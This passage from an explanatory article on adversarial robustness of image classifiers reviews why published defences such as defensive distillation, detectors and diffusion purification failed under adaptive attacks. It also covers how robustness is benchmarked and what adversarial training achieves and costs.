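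Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average (range 60.7% to 73.2%), while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a classifier's robust accuracy and its agreement with people.

All the images were artificial and chosen to be divisive, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. The study also included no ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't show whether robust classifiers are closer to people than ordinary ones are. Still, the gap is not surprising, because adversarial training taught these classifiers to keep their answers stable when each value of a photograph changes by up to four brightness levels, and that requirement doesn't determine where one category should end and another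 begin beyond that range.

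## Why did many defences fail when they were tested again?

Robust accuracy measures a classifier's performance only against the attacks that testers ran. A defence can raise it by removing adversarial examples or merely by making them harder for one kind of attack to find, and testers can't tell which has happened until they try a better attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designers have to show that no attack works.

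### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed an early defence that seemed to work very well. Defensive distillation changes the softmax by dividing every logit by a constant $T$, called the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It has four steps:

1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, for example 80% "seven" and 20% "one".
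3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities instead of the original labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

The designers hoped that the softer labels would stop the network from overfitting and so remove its blind spots. They reported that the success rate of existing attacks fell from about 95% to 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner found that the attacks had failed for a numerical reason. At a temperature of $T = 100$, logits of 5, 2 and 0 give nearly equal probabilities, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, such as 500, 200 and 0. At a temperature of 1, these give the second class a probability of about $10^{-130}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, this probability and the gradient of the loss both round to zero, so an attack such as L-BFGS stops before it has searched. Dividing the logits by $T$ again made L-BFGS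 work, but the same fix did not help FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks on defensive distillation, which use the logits directly, succeeded on 100% of images under all three norms. On MNIST, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had no effect on the average size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the distilled network needed larger perturbations than the ordinary one (an average L2 norm of 0.60 compared with 0.33 for random targets), so their verdict that distillation adds "almost no value" is slightly harsh. But these perturbations are still small, and distillation gave far less protection than the originally reported attack success rate of 0.5% suggested.

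### Gradient masking

Researchers call this gradient masking: the adversarial examples are still there, but the gradient no longer leads to them. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable, and distinguish three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step such as rounding, whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly.
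- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time. The gradient for one random draw may be useless for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit, typically because the defence runs a network many times in a row.

They also list five signs that a test has run into masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
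- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, although it could replace them altogether.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs, so a clean result on all five is not proof of robustness.

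### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed but did not prove robustness to white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The team's new attacks overcame six of these completely and one partially, within each paper's own threat model.

They dealt with each form of masking separately. For shattered gradients, they ran the defence normally to get the classifier's output, but replaced the step that broke the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step changes the image only slightly, the approximation can treat the image as unchanged. They called this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For defences that used randomness, they averaged gradients over many random draws, which is the EOT method used to make the turtle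 that was classified as a rifle. The table shows four of the seven defences.

| Defence | What it does to the input | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy when retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Compresses the image, or rebuilds it from patches of clean images | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
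| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Resizes the image and pads it by random amounts | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Uses a generative model to find a more probable image nearby | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding reduced robustness here, since an adversarially trained network without it kept about 50% accuracy. One of the warning signs was already in its own paper, where examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67% but the white-box attack cut it only to 80%.

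Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing as a defence, had dismissed an attack over many random draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times it was tested.

Of the two author teams that commented, one said its input transformations might be a stronger defence against an attacker who does not know exactly how they rebuild the image. The other said it had never intended its method for detecting adversarial examples as a defence, though its paper argued that the method was hard to evade. The two papers whose claims held up both used forms of adversarial training.

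Researchers later tested some of these defences in new settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests them on web pages that an AI agent views as images. When the attacker did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively, when the attacker knew the defence. The test used only 60 pages, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the drop is far larger than the margin of error.

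### Thirteen more

After 2018, researchers responded to the criticism by including an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, in almost every new defence paper. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested thirteen such defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. In most cases the defended classifier ended up no better than an undefended one.

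Many defences failed when they were tested again because the original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The later attacks did not need new techniques. One defence, k-winners-take-all, deliberately made gradients useless to attackers by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. Changing an image by a tenth of a percent could then make the network's output jump. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The defence had therefore destroyed most of the benefit of the adversarial training it was combined with.

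Other defences hindered gradient attacks less deliberately. One took the logarithm of the exponential of its output, which changes nothing mathematically but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Removing that step broke the defence. Another combined three networks, four scoring terms and a detector. Trying thousands of random perturbations per image reduced its MNIST accuracy to below 50%, although the gradient attacks in the original paper had been much less effective.

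Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the authors before publishing. Every team acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply. The retests show that including an adaptive attack in a paper is not enough if the attack is a poor one. They do not show that every idea behind the thirteen defences is worthless. The defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample.

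### Detectors

A system could recognise adversarial examples and refuse to answer, rather than classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors in 2017, according to a review of broken defences in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

A later detector, "The Odds are Odd", relied on the idea that adversarial examples are more sensitive to noise than ordinary images. It measures how much of the predicted class's lead over another class disappears when noise is added. If $y$ is the predicted class, $i$ another class and $n$ the noise, the lost lead is

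$$\left[z_y(x) - z_i(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_n\left[z_y(x+n) - z_i(x+n)\right]$$

If this is unusually large for any class $i$, the detector rejects the image. Standard attacks trigger it easily. PGD makes the network extremely confident in the wrong class, so noise can shrink that class's lead by a large amount. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, so a little noise often changes the label back. The paper reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

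Tramèr and colleagues instead perturbed each image until its logits resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and needed more computation caught 10%. When they also averaged over the noise, detection fell to 0%, lower than the rate at which the detector rejects unaltered images. The detector had learned to recognise patterns produced by particular attacks, and an attacker can change those patterns.

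Detectors can also look strong because an attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector together, and an attack that simply adds the two losses may reduce mostly one of them. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) kept the two aims from interfering, which was enough to evade four more published detectors.

### Purification with diffusion models

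Purification tries to clean an image before the classifier sees it. PixelDefend was an early example, but most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known one, DiffPure:

1. Add random noise to the input, enough to drown the perturbation but not the content of the picture.
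2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise over many small steps.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

DiffPure needs no adversarial training, and it seemed to work better than defences that use it. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's original evaluation gave a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10.

Diffusion-based purification is hard to test because it is random and runs a large network dozens of times. Computing the full gradient can take more memory than a researcher has. Many evaluations therefore used approximate gradients from BPDA, while the DiffPure evaluation used a numerical method that is exact in theory but can be inaccurate in practice. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients directly, through the whole defence where they could and otherwise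 through a copy with fewer denoising steps. Their attacks on CIFAR-10 had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Purifier | Robust accuracy with BPDA | Robust accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | 47.2% | 0% |

*ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% for DiffPure in a separate test with full gradients, so the shortened copy does not seem to have caused the lower figure.

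*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA gave misleading results for diffusion purifiers. JPEG compression leaves a clean image almost unchanged, so an attacker can treat it as doing nothing and still get a usable gradient. A diffusion purifier redraws parts of even a clean image, so the same approximation gives a poor gradient. The paper also finds that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth or redirect the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes much of the protection to randomness. When the attacker knew the random numbers in advance, the models showed little ability to remove perturbations.

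When a defence relies on randomness, its protection depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose a purifier leads to the right label 60% of the time for a particular adversarial image. A test that runs the image once will count it as safe 60% of the time. If the draws are independent, an attacker who submits it ten times has a $1 - 0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%, chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, criticise single-run tests for this reason, and add that averaging gradients over all the random draws can weaken an attack. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, blame inaccurate gradients as well as single-run tests, and conclude that the defence "collapses" once both are corrected. The single-run figure is still the relevant one for a system that gives an attacker only one try.

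Retests from 2025 and 2026 also found attacks that greatly reduced accuracy. In a small test of a diffusion purifier in *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack with an approximate gradient left accuracy at 69%, no lower than without the attack. A second attack, which took two days on two large GPUs, reduced it to an average of 28.1%. In *TARO* (2026), an attack from DiffBreak that makes smooth, large-scale changes reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. That attack keeps images perceptually similar but does not stay within a norm budget, so the result can't be compared directly with the 46.8% above.

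New purifiers still report high robustness. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% under its own adaptive attack, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier method. The attack has access to the purifier's random numbers, which is an improvement on older tests. But it runs for only 20 steps and relies on BPDA, which overstated the robustness of all four purifiers in the table, so the figure needs an independent retest before anyone relies on it.

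### How researchers measure robustness now

The standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 to remove the need for hand-tuned settings. It runs four attacks in sequence, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

- APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation.
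- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so can expose some kinds of masking.

The second loss guards against the problem that defeated attacks on defensive distillation. Writing $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the largest and third-largest logits, it is

$$L = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For logits of 5, 2 and 0 with the first class correct, this gives −3/5, or −0.6. Logits of 500, 200 and 0 give the same value, so scaling up a network's logits doesn't hide its gradient.

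RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed budgets, such as 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10. Its rules exclude defences that make random choices at test time, have gradients that are mostly zero, or run an optimisation loop on each input. These restrictions closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradients. The leaderboard also accepts results from stronger, adaptive attacks and lowers a model's score accordingly. Its scores are therefore fairly reliable for the ordinary, deterministic networks it admits, most of which use adversarial training.

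Outside those limits, AutoAttack can badly overestimate robustness. Lee and Kim measured DiffPure's accuracy at 63.6% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD averaged over random draws. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) breaks a newer kind of defence that adds "dummy" classes during training. Adversarial examples tend to land in a dummy class, which the defence then maps back to the correct label. An attack that only pushes the image away from its true class therefore tends to fail, and a successful one has to push it away from the dummy class as well.

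Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) reports an early attempt to automate them with language-model agents. The best agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These results date from March 2025 and are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

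Scoring errors can also make a defence look more robust than it is. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) examines test-time defences for models that match images with text, and finds reported robust accuracies as high as 85.3% for a model with a clean accuracy of 66.5%. The attack uses the true label to decide which way to push the image. If the model was already wrong, a defence that pushes back hard can reach the right label by accident, and this counts as robustness. The paper therefore attacks only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

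### Is one budget enough?

A leaderboard that uses a single perturbation budget can also hide differences between defences. *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, examines 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models over a range of budgets. As the budget changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places in the L∞ ranking. At the standard L2 budget, a network trained against three norms at once kept 58.9% accuracy and one trained only against L∞ attacks kept 71.1%, but the first was more accurate at larger budgets. Rankings also depended on the norm, and the model that ranked first on CIFAR-10 under L∞ came 16th under L2.

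Some of these changes in ranking are expected, because the ranking at a tiny budget mostly reflects clean accuracy, and many of the models in the L2 comparison were trained against a different norm. In the paper's L∞ tests, only one pair of models swapped places at budgets above the standard one. The leaderboard's L∞ order is therefore more stable than it appears from the headline numbers, at least at larger budgets.

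The proposed alternative is to combine minimum-norm attacks, because a single run of each gives results for every perturbation budget. A greedy procedure built the combinations using 17 of the models, adding at each stage the attack that brought the most improvement per pass through the network. On the other 13 models, with 12,000 passes per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole range of budgets for all 13 under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L∞.

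At the standard budgets alone, the result depends on the norm. The combinations were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models under L2 and on 10 under L1. Under L2, they lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. Under L∞, the most common setting, they matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 models, and AutoAttack was better by an average of 0.2 points. This small difference suggests that the L∞ scores of well-studied models are close to what any current gradient attack can achieve. The combinations are also less suited to defences that mask their gradients, because they contain only gradient-based attacks, while AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which searches without gradients.

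## How much does adversarial training help, and what does it cost?

The two defences that survived Athalye and colleagues' retests both used adversarial training, and so do most of the models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The method generates adversarial examples against a network as it learns and trains the network on them. On CIFAR-10, it has raised robust accuracy at the usual limit on perturbation size from almost zero to about 75%. But training takes far more computation, accuracy on unaltered images falls, and the protection is strongest against the kind of perturbation used in training.

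### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that give a low loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L_w(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's fixed-budget problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. Each training step deals with one and then the other:

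1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image, for example with ten steps of 2 brightness levels and a budget of 8.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using their true labels.
4. Move the weights a small step against the gradient of that loss.
5. Discard the perturbed images and go on to the next batch. The attack starts afresh each time, because the weights have changed.

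Step 4 ignores how new weights would change the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

In a linear classifier, an attacker with an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ can lower the correct class's score by exactly $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so an input helps only if it adds more to the score than the attacker can subtract. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues described earlier, a faint input with weight $w_i$ adds $0.05 w_i$ to the correct score on average, and the attacker can subtract $0.1 w_i$. The strong input adds $0.9 w_i$ on average and loses the same $0.1 w_i$. Adversarial training therefore removes the faint inputs and keeps the strong one.

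### Why it takes nine times the computation

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the computation in one training iteration in units of forward passes. A forward pass runs the batch through the network once. A backward pass takes about two units if it computes gradients for the weights, but only about one if it computes them for the pixels alone.

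| Part of the iteration | Ordinary training | Training with a ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each forward and back to the pixels | 0 | 20 |
| One look at the unaltered images, for the attack to compare with | 0 | 1 |
| Forward passes for the loss | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass to the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

The last two parts double because this count uses the TRADES loss (explained below), which is computed on both the unaltered and the attacked images. With the plain min-max loss, the total would be 23 units, still nearly eight times the total for ordinary training.

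### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of unaltered MNIST images and FGSM examples. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but FGSM is a weak attack and the network had trained against it.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, its accuracy fell to 45.8%. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar figure for the network on RobustBench, 44%. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinarily trained copy of the network lowered its accuracy only to 86.0%, while those from an independently trained robust copy lowered it to 64.2%.

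The network also had to be large. A robust decision boundary is more complicated because it has to go around a whole region of permitted images instead of a single point. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned to give every image the same label.

### Two ways that training can fail

An FGSM example needs only one attack step, so training on FGSM examples costs less than twice as much as ordinary training. Sometimes it works, but at larger budgets it can collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives these accuracies under AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 networks that trained with four one-step methods:

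| Budget, in brightness levels | Plain FGSM | FGSM from a random start | FGSM with added noise | The paper's method, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 54.9% | 59.8% | 62.1% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 35.8% | 41.7% | 42.4% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 25.9% |

At 8 levels, the plain FGSM network still had a clean accuracy of 84.9%, so ordinary test images would not have revealed the problem. FGSM tries only one point per image, a corner of the permitted region. The network can lower its training loss by curving the loss surface so that this corner is harmless, while other points nearby still fool it. This is gradient masking that arises from training alone. At 2 or 4 levels, the loss is close enough to linear that the corner is near the worst point. Starting from a random point or adding noise makes this masking harder to learn but doesn't rule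 it out.

Robust overfitting develops more slowly and also affects training with many attack steps. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, shows it in a ResNet-18 trained against ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), and then fell as training continued. The simplest remedy is to stop early. Researchers set aside some training images, attack them after every epoch and keep the version of the network that does best on them.

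### TRADES

The min-max loss never looks at unaltered images. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES, which gives clean accuracy and stability separate terms. In the notation of Debenedetti and colleagues, it minimises

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

$f(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class 90% on the unaltered image and 60% on the attacked one. The first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so with β = 5 the total is about 1.24. Training can lower the total by making the network more accurate or by making its answer change less under attack, and β sets the weight of the second goal.

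In principle, a larger β in TRADES increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy, but in practice it can lower both. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), raised β from 3 to 6 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy fell from 71.3% to 70.7%. The best value for convolutional networks in earlier work was 5, so β needs tuning for each design. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work by Li and colleagues that found gradient masking in TRADES under certain settings.

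### More images and larger networks

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with different sizes, losses and numbers of attack steps to see which choices mattered. The use of synthetic images, the choice of loss and the number of weights predicted robust accuracy best. When synthetic images were available, the choice of loss mattered less and size mattered more.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. Image generators, mostly diffusion models, can supply tens of millions of new ones. Wu and colleagues varied the proportion of synthetic images in training and measured the accuracy of the resulting transformers under a 40-step PGD attack:

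| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Synthetic images thus improved both kinds of accuracy, and by the end the real images made little difference. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so they probably gain more from synthetic images than convolutional networks do. Larger models and longer training also helped. A transformer trained for 2,000 epochs reached 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a larger one trained for 10,000 epochs reached 75.0%.

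Adding computation alone improves robustness slowly. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a curve to their best networks in which robust accuracy is proportional to training computation raised to the power 0.01. On that curve, ten times the computation would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only about 61.4%, while carbon emissions would rise almost ninefold. However, their runs used at most a million synthetic images, which may have limited the larger runs.

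### Is there a ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues studied the same question with far more data. They trained WideResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights. The training sets had 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from the number of weights $N$ and the number of images $D$. For perfect synthetic images, the formula is

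$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that would remain no matter how large they became. For imperfect images, $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality, which the researchers measured with FID. This score measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones.

According to the fits, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. The previous leading approach used a network of 267 million weights, which was too large for the computation used to train it, and reached 70.7% robust accuracy. With the same training computation, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.6%. The largest run used 500 million training samples and over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack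 and 93.68% clean accuracy.

The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about the same figure, and estimate that reaching it would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. That is up to a billion times the computation of their largest run, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. It also assumes that the training method and network design stay the same. The two formulas that model image quality gave somewhat different values of $E$ for perfect images (0.48 and 0.52). The evidence that scaling this recipe further is impractical seems strong, but the exact accuracy at which it would level off is much less certain.

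### Attacked images that also fool people

To find out why there might be a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified these images, and the people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

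The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class.

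This seems to conflict with the common assumption that a change of 8 brightness levels does not alter an image's true label. But a robust network is unaffected by most of the faint patterns that fool an ordinary one, so the attacker has to change visible features instead. On a 32 by 32 pixel image, those changes can be enough to make one animal look like another.

The study was small, and its participants had an interest in the result. People also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong, so the attack explains only part of the 10% human error. The agreement between the human figure and the predicted ceiling could be a coincidence, since the attacker designed these images to fool one network, not people. Still, the invalid images do not account for most of the network's mistakes, because removing them raises its score only to 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people.

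### Scores in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaders of RobustBench as of July 2026 and notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The table also includes two results from outside that list. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
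|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet, leaderboard leader | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues' transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet, leaderboard leader | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues' transformer | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L, leaderboard leader | 78.80% | 62.12% |
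| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% |

No higher CIFAR-10 score at this budget seems to have appeared since. The transformer is arguably the better CIFAR-10 model, because out of 10,000 images it correctly classifies 31 fewer when they are attacked but 216 more when they are unaltered. Some recent work focuses on smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99%, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

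The leaders on all three datasets also use an add-on, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which inserts a filter before each activation function in a trained robust network. If an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average. With an average of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.05, for example, 0.43 becomes 0.40 but 0.50 stays unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse raised the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%.

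The filter's gradient is zero near the average, which is a typical cause of gradient masking. AutoAttack's Square Attack stage partly guards against this, but the extra 1.6 points are still less reliable than the 73.71% they are added to.

AdvXL, the ImageNet model with the highest score, owes its result to scale. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web. Because the images had captions instead of class labels, the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption. To reduce computation, they first trained on shrunken images with a weak attack, then briefly on full-size images with three attack steps. In a smaller test, shrinking the images cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final full-size stage,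 robust accuracy fell to 39.3%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually don't report how accurate an ordinary model would be. Bunzel therefore compared each of the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with the best ordinary model on the same dataset and, where a published figure existed, with an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset, norm and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to the same architecture |
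|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column better measures how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs or more training data. But only 10 of the CIFAR-100 models and 9 of the CIFAR-10 L2 models had an exact match. This loss has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 77.4% for those from 2024. AdvXL's 83.9% is slightly above the 83.1% median for ordinary versions of the leaderboard's ImageNet architectures, but AdvXL was trained on about a thousand times as many images.

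Whether a user should accept this loss of accuracy depends on how common attacks are. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly and the most robust one 93.6%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image and the robust one on about 25% of them, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. The threshold is lower if mistakes under attack do more harm than others.

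### Other norms, other budgets and other changes

A network learns to resist the perturbations used in its training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that budget. Changing the norm can lower accuracy as much. AdvXL used only L∞ attacks in training, and Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.0% under that norm, 70.4% under L2 with a budget of 2, and 46.7% under L1 with a budget of 75.

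Robustness carries over unevenly between norms because each norm permits different changes to an image. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 4/255 may change all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image by up to 4 levels each. An L1 attacker with a budget of 75 may switch 75 values from black to white, a change of 255 levels each. Training against one of these attackers therefore doesn't cover all the changes the other can make. Training against several norms at once helps, but the resulting network can be less accurate at standard budgets, as the CIFAR-10 comparison in the last section showed. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that replacing a transformer's first layer with a few convolutional ones improved robustness both to the norm used in training and to other norms.

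Many changes that leave an object recognisable do not fit any norm budget. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 ImageNet models on coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, artistic renditions and other alterations. They also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on training sets in which half the images were masked. The fine-tuned networks handled masks of new shapes but not new colours. Six people classified masked images from ten classes with more than 93% accuracy, even with the heaviest masks.

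In the same tests, the attack success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower with a tenfold increase in model size, and 3.2 points lower with a tenfold increase in training data. The alterations were fixed in advance, not optimised against each model, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the models would resist a determined attacker. To defend against such attackers, some researchers propose to keep retraining a model as new kinds of attack appear, which *Auto-ART* calls continual adaptive robustness, but this can only address attacks that the defender already knows about.

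## What can be proved about a classifier's robustness?

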